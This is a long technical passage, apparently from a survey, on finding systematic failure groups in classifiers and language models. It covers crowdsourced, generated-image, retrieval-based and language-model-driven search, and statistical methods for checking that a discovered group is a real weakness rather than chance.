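HiBug2 reverses the usual order by first labeling every image in words and then looking for combinations of words where the model has low accuracy. An attribute is a characteristic such as "pose", and a tag is one of its values, such as "lying down".

An OpenAI language model that accepts images proposes the attributes. Chen and colleagues found that earlier methods concentrated on the main object, so they also ask the model for attributes of the background and of the whole image, such as lighting and resolution. They show it pairs of images from the dataset and ask for the differences, and they ask which properties could make two similar classes hard to tell apart or hide part of an object. The model then lists possible tags for each attribute, adds more using a sample of the images, and tags the whole dataset.

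Next, the program searches the combinations, starting with single tags and adding one at a time. As in SliceLine, it can discard any combination with too few images, here fewer than ten, along with everything built on it. It also removes a combination if adding the last tag raised accuracy, since that tag does not help explain the errors. The search ran 510 times faster than trying every combination and returned about 500 error slices for CLIP as an image classifier. HiBug2 can also predict weak combinations that the collected images do not contain, and accuracy was up to 64.6% lower on some of these.

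This order guarantees that the members of a group share a description, provided the tags are right. Tagging mistakes matter most for rare properties. Suppose 20 of 1,000 dogs are white, and the language model wrongly tags 2% of the others as white. The "white" group then has about 40 dogs, and about half of them are not white. A classifier that fails on every white dog and on 3% of the rest would have an error rate of about 52% in this group, instead of the 100% it would have with correct tags.

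A clear description can also make a chance result look like a finding. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors fall at random, about 1.3% of groups of ten images will contain four or more errors. Among 10,000 groups of that size, about 130 would have an accuracy of 60% or less by chance, and each would have a readable label, such as "brown dog, indoors, lying down, dim light".

Grouping first has the opposite weakness, because failures that lie close together in the embedding may have several things in common, or nothing that a person would recognise. The naming step will produce a phrase in either case. People shown the same group may also disagree about what its failures have in common.

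Describing first and grouping first differ most when the failures are caused by a factor the method has no word for. Suppose a classifier fails on dogs with wet fur, and the listed attributes are colour, pose, background and lighting. A method that describes first will spread the wet dogs over many combinations of attributes, each with a nearly ordinary error rate, so nothing will show that an attribute is missing. A method that groups first may gather the wet dogs and mislabel the group, but someone can still look at the photographs.

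Jain and colleagues found a similar case in a classifier for fluid around the lungs. Among the X-rays without fluid, the images furthest towards the error side looked blurrier and darker than the rest. The researchers suspected the patient's position during the X-ray. Images taken from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand, made up 38% of this class but 60% of the images in it that the method flagged as likely errors. The researchers found this pattern by looking at the most extreme images and then checking the records; no caption had named the position.

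## Finding failures that the collected data do not contain

Suppose none of the company's photographs shows a hairless cat. The classifier may label every hairless cat a dog, but searching or clustering those photographs will not reveal the error. The company needs new inputs. It can pay people to look for failures, or use programs that generate inputs or retrieve them from a much larger collection.

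### Paying people to beat the model

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, studied a classifier that helps companies avoid advertising on web pages that contain hate speech. At most about one page in 1,000 does, so a random sample of 20,000 pages will contain about 20. If the classifier is right on 95% of the pages in each class (the paper misprints this accuracy as an "error rate"), it will miss one of those 20. Checking the whole sample to find that page will also turn up about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier flagged by mistake.

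Waiting for complaints doesn't help much. A bank eventually hears from customers about fraud it missed, but usually nobody tells the company about a hate-speech page that its classifier passed as harmless. Checking the least certain pages would mostly turn up known unknowns. The researchers therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to find pages that the classifier got wrong. They went through four designs:

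1. Workers submitted web addresses for one cent per five, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Trusted judges decided the true label, which took anywhere from minutes to hours, so workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well.
2. The system showed the classifier's answer at once and awarded provisional points, which turned into money when a judge confirmed the error. Workers then sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.
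3. The researchers split the job into two tasks, one for missed hate speech and one for false alarms. The system could now immediately reject pages that did not fit the task.
4. The bonus became proportional to the classifier's confidence. An error at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned less.

The researchers tested the final design on the hate-speech classifier and on another that detects adult content. They compared the workers' submissions with a sample containing equal numbers of pages from each range of confidence scores, a standard check that includes more uncertain pages than a plain random sample. The hate-speech classifier had misclassified 27% of the workers' submissions and 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labeled the page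 harmless with 100% confidence, whereas it was uncertain in most of the errors in the sample.

These percentages are based on the pages workers submitted, not all the pages they looked at. Workers saw the classifier's answer before submitting and could drop the pages it got right, so the percentages don't measure how much effort it took to find each error. The severity of the errors is better evidence for the method, since the usual check rarely finds confident errors.

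The errors the workers found also had patterns in common. A new model trained on some of those pages could classify the rest well, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. It did poorly on the sampled pages, and a model trained on the sampled pages did poorly on the workers' pages, so the two approaches had found different weaknesses. Some of the regularity may come from the workers, for instance if one person submitted many pages from the same website.

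People can also contribute knowledge that the engineers lack. Attenberg and colleagues mention hatred of dwarves and of data miners as real examples of rare hate speech. An engineer listing possible targets would probably leave out both, but a single worker who has seen such a page can submit it.

### Giving people a rule to break

Workers in Beat the Machine had to guess where the classifier was weak. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, gave them a hint. A program first learns short rules that approximate when the model confidently predicts the critical class. One rule might be that a film review is positive if it contains "best" and lacks "bad". The worker sees a review that fits the rule and has three options:

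- report that the review is really negative, which means the model is already wrong
- rewrite the review so that it is negative but still fits the rule
- give up

For example, a worker could change "the best film of the year" to "the best thing about this film is that it ends".

The researchers tested this on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, after removing part of the training data to create blind spots. Total utility was 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than with Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit. An advantage is unsurprising, because the bandit can find only the errors in a fixed pool, while a worker can change a correctly classified review into one that the classifier gets wrong. Choosing the rules at random worked about as well as choosing them with a bandit. Showing workers a rule helped greatly on the food reviews and text messages but not on the film reviews, where the rules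 matched the classifier poorly.

People can rewrite a review quickly, but few can produce a convincing photograph on request. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) argue in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* that asking workers to create images that make a model fail is unrealistic, and that even searching the web for such images is hard to do at scale.

Google's CATS4ML challenge, described in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021), invited participants to search Open Images, a public set of photographs, for pictures that models get wrong on any of 24 labels. A picture earned points if human raters disagreed with the average score of several models. The photographs are real and unaltered, so the failures are not artificial. But participants could not find failures on pictures outside Open Images, and averaging over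 several models can hide a weakness that only one of them has.

### Generating images and captioning the failures

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, automated the hunt for failing images. Their method works as follows:

1. A text-to-image model draws many pictures of one class from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate.
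2. A program groups the misclassified pictures by wrong label and by appearance.
3. A captioning model describes each group in short sentences, such as "it is on a yellow flower".
4. The text-to-image model draws new pictures from the caption. If the classifier fails on these more often than the baseline, the caption describes a possible blind spot.
5. The program shortens the caption by testing each sentence separately and then dropping adjectives.

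The fourth step tests the description on new images, which is an advantage over describing a cluster of existing photographs. The researchers applied the method to ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet. They counted an answer as wrong only if none of the network's top three labels was closely related to the right one.

| Prompt | Any serious error | Specific error |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | 0.48% | 0.0014% called a bee |
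| A fly on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% called a bee |
| A crayfish | 0.93% | 0.00047% called a chain-link fence |
| A crayfish in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% called a chain-link fence |

The researchers chose by hand which wrong labels to look for, bee and fence, but the program found the flower and the net. Adding the net made the fence error 3,721 times as common. The ratio is so large mainly because the error was very rare at first, with only 20 cases in 4.3 million pictures of crayfish. Even with the net, the classifier made a serious error on only about one picture in 16.

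To check that the failures did not depend on one generator, the researchers generated 30 pictures per prompt with a second one, DALL·E 2. The classifier labelled none of the flies as bees with the plain prompt, but nine of 30 when the prompt included a flower. On real photographs from Google Image Search, errors rose from zero to two in 30 for flies and from zero to four in 30 for crayfish. The real photographs are weaker evidence because, even if flowers made no difference, both bee errors would fall among the flower pictures about 25% of the time. The corresponding figure for the four fence errors is 6%.

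The generated pictures were also much easier to classify than real ones. The classifier failed on 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish in ImageNet's test photographs, far more than on pictures from the plain prompts. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator draws typical, conservative examples. The failure rate on generated images is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on real ones, but comparing rates between two prompts may still be informative.

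Typical pictures also limit what the search can find. For Persian cats, the search found that a green background made the classifier more likely to answer "snow leopard". The researchers then wrote their own prompt, describing the cat walking in snow. With this prompt, the snow leopard error was five times as common as with the green background, and the classifier made serious errors on 8.15% of the pictures. The search had missed this larger weakness, probably because the generator seldom adds snow unless it is in the prompt.

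### Searching over prompts

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) tests classifiers on generated images of rare conditions. Domain experts list properties that could matter, such as the colour of a car or the weather, and possible values for each. A template turns each combination of values into a prompt, a text-to-image model generates the images, and a program ranks the combinations by the classifier's confidence in the correct class. The researchers found rare kinds of minivan that one classifier tended to mislabel as snowploughs and another as police vans.

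Six properties with five values each give 15,625 combinations. Combinatorial testing uses fewer prompts by requiring only that every pair of values, or every triple, appears in at least one prompt. For these six properties, 25 well-chosen prompts cover every pair, but they may miss a failure that requires three particular values together.

The generator sometimes draws the wrong thing, and a few such pictures could dominate the average score for a prompt, so Metzen and colleagues use the median. If 3 of 20 pictures show no minivan, the classifier's low scores on those three barely affect the median. But using the median also makes it harder to notice factors that nobody listed. Suppose the generator puts a roof box on a quarter of the minivans, and the classifier fails on all of these. The median will still be high, and only someone who looks at the individual failures will notice the roof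 boxes. The method covers combinations of properties that experts have already listed well, but it discards some of the evidence about other properties.

### Combining people with retrieval

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that helps a person find a vision model's failures. The person names a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web. The person then marks a few of the model's answers as right, wrong or off-topic. The next search combines the embedding of the topic with those of up to three marked images, preferably failures, to find more pictures like them. A small classifier trained on the person's marks puts likely failures first.

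When one topic is exhausted, the language model GPT-3 suggests others. It answers prompts such as "List some unusual varieties of stop sign", and it is also given the topics that have produced the most failures so far. The person can ignore any suggestion that seems pointless.

Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related subject tried AdaVision in sessions of 15 to 20 minutes. They found nearly twice as many failures as with a plain CLIP search. Twelve of them found at least two separate weaknesses with AdaVision, while only one did with the plain search. One classifier tended to label pictures of bananas on kitchen counters as microwaves. Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow.

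The researchers also compared AdaVision with Domino, which clusters errors in existing data. They took 30 descriptions from each method, retrieved new images that matched them, and measured how often the classifier failed. For ViT-H/14, a strong classifier, the average failure rate was 28.5% with AdaVision and 7 to 9% with two versions of Domino. For the weaker ResNet-50, it was 56.9% with AdaVision and 20 to 25% with Domino. These averages exclude the many Domino descriptions that made no sense or did not mention the right object.

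Domino relied on a classifier's test-set errors, and a strong classifier makes few of them. Its descriptions could also be clear but miss the cause of the errors. For example, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom." AdaVision's users could immediately test a hypothesis like this one and revise it.

The comparison favoured AdaVision in one respect, because the new images came from the same collection its users had searched, though the researchers excluded images those users had already seen. This seems not to have mattered much, since ViT-H/14 still failed on 23.3% of images from Google Image Search for the same topics.

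Retrieval returns existing images, which avoids the mistakes of an image generator, but it can only find failures on images that are in the collection. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may be unsuitable for medical or satellite images, and that CLIP retrieves less accurately when a description involves several relationships, such as "a dog behind a cat that is looking at a bird".

### Alternating broad and local search for language models

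A program can write a new question for a language model as easily as a person can, but it also needs a correct answer to compare with the model's. ProbeLLM, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, tested on twelve language models, starts from benchmark questions and alternates between two ways of writing new ones:

- **Broad search.** The program clusters the questions asked so far and shows one from each cluster to a question-writing model, usually GPT-5.2. That model then has to write a question on a different topic.
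- **Local search.** The question-writing model makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name or a number, to see whether the failure recurs.

The questions form two trees, one for broad search and one for local search, with each new question based on an earlier one. To choose where to continue, the program moves down the tree, picking branches by their failure rate so far plus a bonus for those with few tries, much as the 2016 bandit picks partitions. It uses the same kind of rule to choose between broad and local search. Unlike partitions, the branches do not run out, because the question-writing model can always add more.

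The question-writing model can run Python code and search the web to work out the correct answer. GPT-5.2 also judges whether the tested model's reply matches that answer. A program then clusters the failures using both the question and a description of what went wrong. A language model describes each cluster from a few typical failures and some borderline ones, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs help show where the weakness ends. One cluster contained database designs that stored authors' names in the books table despite having a separate authors table.

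Each model answered 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks, with error rates from 31% to 90%. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, ProbeLLM's questions produced error rates of 71 to 90%, compared with 38 to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier automatic method. That model's errors on the original benchmarks formed four large clusters. A similar number of errors found by ProbeLLM formed 19 clusters, few of which overlapped with the benchmark clusters. For the five models with published figures, 32 to 51% of the failures did not fit into any cluster and so still have no description.

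In a separate comparison of OpenAI models, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, to 29% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the number of clusters fell from 16 to 5. The search returns to topics where a model has already failed, so these figures do not measure error rates in ordinary use.

The results also depend on which model writes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% wrong when Llama 3.3 70B did. Llama's questions may have exposed more real weaknesses, or more of its reference answers may have been wrong. Huang and colleagues had five people check a sample of ProbeLLM's questions, and the checkers judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. If the other 6% are wrong, they could account for up to about a fifth of the failures of a model with a 29% error rate, but less than a tenth for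 a model with an 80% error rate. Wrong reference answers therefore matter most for the strongest models. They can also misdirect the search, because the program may count a correct answer as a failure and write more questions similar to that one.

### Failures that belong to the generator

*FAILURE ATLAS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) maps blind spots in image generators with a program called FailureAtlas, which combines 758 things, such as "dog" or "bridge", with 437 attributes, such as "jumping" or "wooden". The image generator produces 25 pictures for each combination. Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that accepts images, then answers multiple-choice questions about the pictures. If fewer than 80% of its answers match the prompt, the combination counts as an error slice.

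There are about 7.4 million combinations with at most two attributes. The program starts with the things alone and adds one attribute at a time. If the generator cannot draw a dog, the program skips jumping dogs and everything else that includes a dog. A small network also learns from the results so far to predict which combinations will fail, and the program tests those first. This roughly doubled how fast the program found errors.

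| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | SDXL Turbo (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Things that failed without any attribute | 162 of 758 | 91 of 758 |
| Combinations tested | 439,467 | 1,040,415 |
| Error slices found | 247,430 | 439,942 |

SDXL Turbo is the better generator but has more error slices. It failed less often on simple prompts, so the program skipped fewer of the longer ones. This makes the first row a fairer comparison than the last.

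The totals are also uncertain because the judge makes mistakes. It agreed with people 96% of the time on things but only about 84% on attributes, and its errors probably pushed some combinations below the 80% threshold. Still, many of the failures are easy to see. SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when asked for a paper helicopter. In a few trials with newer generators from 2024, Stable Diffusion 3.5 often drew a red tomato instead of a pink one, and Flux.1-dev seldom produced a square camera.

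Suppose an engineer uses such a generator to test a toy classifier on paper helicopters, but the generator draws a paper aeroplane. The classifier correctly answers "aeroplane", and the test records a failure. Wiles and colleagues estimate that their generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even for unambiguous prompts. That is higher than all their baseline failure rates, so the error must be less common for those classes or often too small to count. The generator makes more errors on more complicated prompts. For example, one picture for "saltshaker" with a slice of lemon on its side showed the lemon but no saltshaker.

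In a larger experiment by Wiles and colleagues, 78% of the failures of one ResNet-50 recurred in a second copy trained from a different random start, which suggests that the failures are more than accidents of one training run. But every classifier will fail on a picture that was supposed to show a saltshaker and doesn't, so only looking at the picture can rule out a mistake by the generator.

A picture can also show the right object and still be unlike anything the classifier will meet, for example because it looks like a painting. AdaVision lets users mark unrealistic images as off-topic. Another option is to use the generated picture only as a guide. *GHOST* describes a method of this kind, DASH, which looks for false claims by models that answer questions about images.<br>

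According to *GHOST* (2025), DASH ends by retrieving real images that resemble the generated ones, so the failures it reports are on real pictures.

### How often the failure will occur

Even a genuine failure may be too rare to matter. The number of errors it causes in use is

number of inputs × share of inputs of this kind × failure rate on them

A generator can help estimate only the last of these. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier fails on 60% of white dogs. If one photograph in 50 shows a white dog, this causes 120 errors in every 10,000 photographs. If only one in 5,000 does, it causes about one error.

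The generator's pictures are a poor guide to these shares. Wiles and colleagues found a blue crayfish in 9 of 100 generated pictures of crayfish, although only about one real crayfish in 10,000 turns blue. If a classifier failed on every blue crayfish, the test would overstate the resulting errors about 900-fold. Underestimates are harder to notice, because common kinds of input that the generator rarely produces will hardly appear in the results.

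Failures found by people also don't show how common those failures are. Beat the Machine paid people for finding confident errors, regardless of how many people would visit the page. To learn how common a failure is, the company has to count it in a random sample of its own inputs.

### What people and generators can each imagine

People are good at guessing what might confuse a model. The researchers who put the Persian cat in snow probably thought of it because snow leopards live there. People do run out of ideas, though. Gao and colleagues note that people find it easy to mark a picture as right or wrong but hard to think of new topics, even for a single object. Their participants rated the difficulty of finding weaknesses at 4.1 out of 5 with the plain search and 3.1 with AdaVision, which suggested topics and sorted the pictures.

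A generator can produce millions of pictures and include details that nobody requested, which is how the net around the crayfish was discovered. But it tends to add details that are common in its training data, and it may leave out others even when the prompt mentions them. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) gave four older generators the captions of real photographs and compared the results with the originals. Bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents appeared much less often than in the photographs, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds appeared more often. A classifier that fails on birds at feeders could therefore pass a test with thousands of generated birds.

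People and generators can make up for some of each other's gaps. A person can ask for pictures of snow, a generator or a large collection can supply them, and the person can then look through the failures for details that no prompt mentioned. This works best for properties that people can see and describe. It is much less likely to reveal a weakness like the one Halimi and colleagues found in chest X-rays, which depended on how the signal divides between coarse and fine detail. Few people would think to ask for that in a prompt, and a generated X-ray may not reproduce it accurately. To find such a weakness, the company needs more real images from the places where it will use the model.

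## Checking that a discovered group is a real weakness

A group made up entirely of errors may not be a real weakness. Suppose the classifier is right on 180 of 200 photographs of zebras with people, and a discovery method returns the 20 errors. If the classifier is also right on 90% of all other photographs, zebras with people are not a blind spot.

The group is missing the 180 photographs that fit the description "zebras with people" and that the classifier got right. A better description would not help, because this one is already accurate.

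When researchers plant the blind spots themselves, they can count false alarms directly. Plumb and colleagues called a returned group false if no single planted blind spot contained at least 80% of its images. On drawn shapes, the share of false groups ranged from 2% for PlaneSpot to 9% for Spotlight. These rates make the methods look better than they are, because the networks made almost no errors outside the planted blind spots. Nobody can calculate the same rate for a model trained on real photographs, because that would require checking every coherent group in the data.

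### What people conclude from a group

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether discovered groups lead people to correct conclusions. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, without planting any errors. For each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four groups from Domino, which clusters CLIP embeddings together with labels and predictions, and the top four from PlaneSpot, which clusters a two-dimensional map of the network's activations. They also made four baseline groups for each object by randomly sampling photographs in which the network had missed it.

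The participants were 15 computer science students who had studied or worked in machine learning. Each saw 12 of the 60 groups, with 20 photographs per group, and did not know which method had produced each group. For each group, they wrote down where they thought the network did worse, marked the photographs that matched their description, and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three people saw each group, which gave 180 hypotheses.

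To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test photographs of that object by similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, without knowing which ones the network had classified correctly. They found at least 15 matches for 136 hypotheses and could not test the other 44. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy on the matches was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 photographs closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli".

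| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Average number of photographs, out of 20, that matched the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino was significantly better than the baseline. Participants found the groups from both methods easier to describe than random errors, but about half of the PlaneSpot hypotheses were wrong.

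Coherence did not predict whether a description was correct. For the two discovery methods, the correlation between the number of matching photographs and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these groups. With fewer than 90 hypotheses, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one. The zebra example suggests why there may be no relationship. A method can take a coherent set of images that the network mostly gets right and pick out only the errors.

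Viewers also disagreed about what they saw. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. The researchers treated two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators did, so agreement would have been lower under a stricter rule.

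The percentages of correct hypotheses depend heavily on how the researchers chose the test photographs. Overall, 51% were correct. This fell to 37% when they compared the matches with all photographs of the object, and rose to 68% when they also changed how CLIP ranked the candidates. Domino came first and the baseline last each time.

The comparison matters because CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views higher. The network found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. A group of ordinary difficulty could therefore score 30 points below the comparison sample if its photographs were less clear.

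The test photographs also came from the same collection as the groups, so they could include the errors that had suggested a hypothesis. Gao and colleagues note that a cluster can overfit a few errors, and then the model will not fail often on new images that match the cluster's description.

### Testing everything that fits the description

Finding all 200 photographs and measuring accuracy on the whole set would solve the zebra problem. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that does this for text. The paper's example is a classifier that seems to flag harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss relevant comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. In a set of hotel reviews, the word "location" appeared in only 6% of the reviews about location. The researchers read 30% of those reviews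 and wrote a longer list of search terms, which still found only 65% of them.

SemSlicer turns the description into a question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" In its best automatic version, it picks eight varied examples from the dataset and has GPT-4 answer the question for each. A smaller, cheaper language model then answers the question for every text in the dataset, guided by these examples. The slice contains every text that got a "yes", whether or not the classifier got that text right.

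Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members they already knew. They measured F1, which is high only if the tool finds most of the members and includes few other texts. The average F1 was 72% for the best automatic version and 76% when a person helped write the question. Seven of the slices had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole, and the automatic version identified all seven, with one false alarm.

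An imperfect slice can be good enough to reveal a weakness. SemSlicer's F1 for selecting comments about women was only 42.5%. The toxicity classifier was right on 93.5% of all comments, 87.3% of those about women, and 89.4% of those SemSlicer selected. The wrongly selected comments shrank the accuracy gap from 6.2 points to 4.1, but it was still visible.

Labelling mistakes can also create a false gap in accuracy. In a test of hate-speech detection, accuracy on comments about gay people was 70.6%, slightly above the overall 69.4%, but it appeared to be 63.8% when SemSlicer chose which comments belonged in the slice. Someone should therefore check a sample of the labels before relying on the result. Labelling 6,000 comments with SemSlicer cost about $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for paid workers. The language models used date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably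 make fewer mistakes.

Seeing the whole slice can also reveal that the description is wrong. One researcher asked SemSlicer for texts about gender and found that many of them only contained "he" or "she". The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances, so Yang and colleagues ran the tool again with that description. Such a change is harmless if no one has seen the model's accuracy on the slice yet. Once someone has, the new description needs to be tested on new data, because people can keep rewording a hypothesis until it fits the errors they have.

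*GH-ESD* uses a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to estimate the probability that a description fits each object in an image, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. It then tests whether errors become more common as this probability rises, since random matching mistakes should not produce a steady increase. However, its main test takes the steepest slope found in any window of objects, and a window can contain as few as five, so chance alone can easily produce a steep slope.

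### Counting the patterns that were tried

A gap across a whole group can still be due to luck, especially if someone tested many groups. Suppose a team tests 41 properties at the 5% significance level, and none of them has any connection with the errors. Each test has a 5% chance of a false finding, so the team should expect 41 × 0.05, or about two. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

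1 − 0.95⁴¹ = 0.88.

A report that presents the two findings and leaves out the other 39 tests will look convincing.

The standard remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which

r-th smallest p-value ≤ q × r / L,

where q is the false discovery rate that the team will accept. The team then reports the r findings with the smallest p-values. With 41 tests and q at 5%, a single finding needs a p-value of at most 0.0012. If five properties stand out together, 0.0061 is enough for each of them.

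L must count every hypothesis tested, including those the tests did not support. If three people describe the same group differently and the team tests each description, that counts as three tests.

The correction works only if the p-values are valid. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives an example that tests which model designs work better. A t-test on cross-validation results, which come from repeatedly splitting the same data, produced three discoveries. A valid test with separate held-out data for each hypothesis gave p-values from 0.13 to 1, so none of the three remained significant. With a larger dataset, the same valid method found all three real improvements and neither of two false ones.

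Testing a blind spot on the images that suggested it causes a similar problem. The 20 zebra images would give an extremely small p-value because the search selected them for being misclassified.

### Decoys and a holdout check

Repantis and colleagues combine several safeguards in a procedure called JANUS, which they tried on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It works as follows:

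1. Fix a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, before looking at the errors in the audit data.
2. Split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. In the discovery set, calculate the gap for each property, meaning the error rate with the property minus the error rate without it.
3. Make decoys by repeatedly picking one of the properties and shuffling its yes-or-no labels across the examples. A decoy keeps the group sizes but has no real connection with the errors, so its gap shows what chance can produce.
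4. Choose the smallest threshold for the size of the gap at which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%.
5. Recalculate the gap in the holdout set for each property that passed. Confirm the property if the gap has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

The estimate in step 4 is

(L / K) × decoys that pass / real properties that pass,

where L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys. For example, if 6 of 10 properties and 4 of 200 decoys pass, the estimate is (10/200) × 4 / 6, or about 3%.

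In a controlled audit, the model had to find a renewal code by following links between tables. It got 102 of 160 questions right. Its error rate was 65% when the path from a project to its code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five of them involved the longer path, so they describe one weakness in several ways. The sixth described questions on which the model made fewer errors, where the needed rows were near the ends of the tables. Repantis and colleagues had deliberately built the longer path into the questions, so the result shows that JANUS can recover a large effect that someone already suspects.

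JANUS confirmed no group as a real weakness on the public benchmarks MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, whose questions are about long documents. The model got 44% of the MuSiQue questions and 51% of the LongBench v2 questions wrong. On the same answers, SliceLine returned groups with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue and 93% on LongBench v2.

In a separate analysis of the LongBench answers, 20 of 34 properties had a gap of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one of these gaps was clearly larger than the decoys' gaps, and it shrank from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set.

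Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the errors so that no property mattered, then counted the procedure's false reports. They measured its power, the chance of confirming a real pattern, by simulating audits of the same sizes in which one property raised the error rate from a base of 40%.

| Audit | False report with JANUS | False report with Benjamini-Hochberg | True gap needed for 80% power with JANUS |
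|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 3.3% | 1.4% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 46–47 points |

A false report means confirming at least one pattern when there are none. Both methods used the same holdout check, and JANUS did worse mainly because it used few decoys. The LongBench audit had 41 properties and 100 decoys, so a property whose gap exceeded every decoy's passed with an estimated false share of zero. If no pattern is real, the largest of the 141 gaps will belong to one of the 41 properties about 29% of the time. In the simulations, at least one property passed the discovery stage 23% of the time. Using 1,000 decoys cut the rate of false reports from about 8% to 4%.

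Benjamini-Hochberg at q = 10% selected the same six properties as the decoys in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks, so the decoys offered no advantage over the standard method. The holdout check reduced false reports for both methods.

The low power matters more for interpreting the benchmark results. When the true gap was 5 to 15 points, JANUS confirmed the pattern in fewer than 10% of the simulations. Some studies count a ten-point gap as a blind spot, so the model may well have blind spots on both benchmarks that these audits were too small to confirm. JANUS also cannot reveal a factor that is missing from its list of properties to test.

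### When a language model does the searching

A language model can propose hypotheses faster than anyone can check them. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, distinguish a failure case, a single example, from a failure mode, a pattern that predicts new examples. They tested several methods that use language models to find patterns in another model's behaviour. None of these methods included a statistical test. In one, an agent questions the model and keeps a research log. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English.

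Madras and colleagues then tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They estimated that at least 40% of each method's patterns were false, and that nearly all were false for some methods. Most of the patterns concerned habits rather than errors, but a hypothesis about errors from the same kind of search would need the same check.

They then used half of the query budget for the search and half to test its hypotheses on new queries. This lowered the false discovery rate to about their 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same total number of queries.

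Their tests use e-values, which work like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that there is no pattern. If the claim is true, the gambler can expect to end up with no more than $1, so a large sum is evidence of a pattern. One way to convert a p-value is

e = 0.5 / √p,

which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5. Three batches of queries with that result multiply to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. This allows a tester to look at the results after each batch and decide whether to continue. With ordinary p-values, stopping as soon as the result is significant would produce too many false findings.

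The evidence required still grows with the number of hypotheses. With 20 hypotheses and a 10% target, a single finding needs an e-value of 20 / 0.1 = 200, while two findings need at least 100 each. The tester normally has to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and allowing for 60 but testing only 20 triples the evidence required. Madras and colleagues suspect that this requirement explains some of the lost discoveries. Their method, DISCO, adjusts to the number actually tested, but its basic version gives the search only a rough range for each e-value and none of the model's outputs. It found more true patterns than the other methods that met the 10% target.

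In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) look for differences between a model and a modified version of it. One language model is given 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. Another then scores new answers against that description without being told which version wrote them. The researchers use all answers to the same prompt either for proposing differences or for testing them, because near-copies in both sets would make the test too easy.

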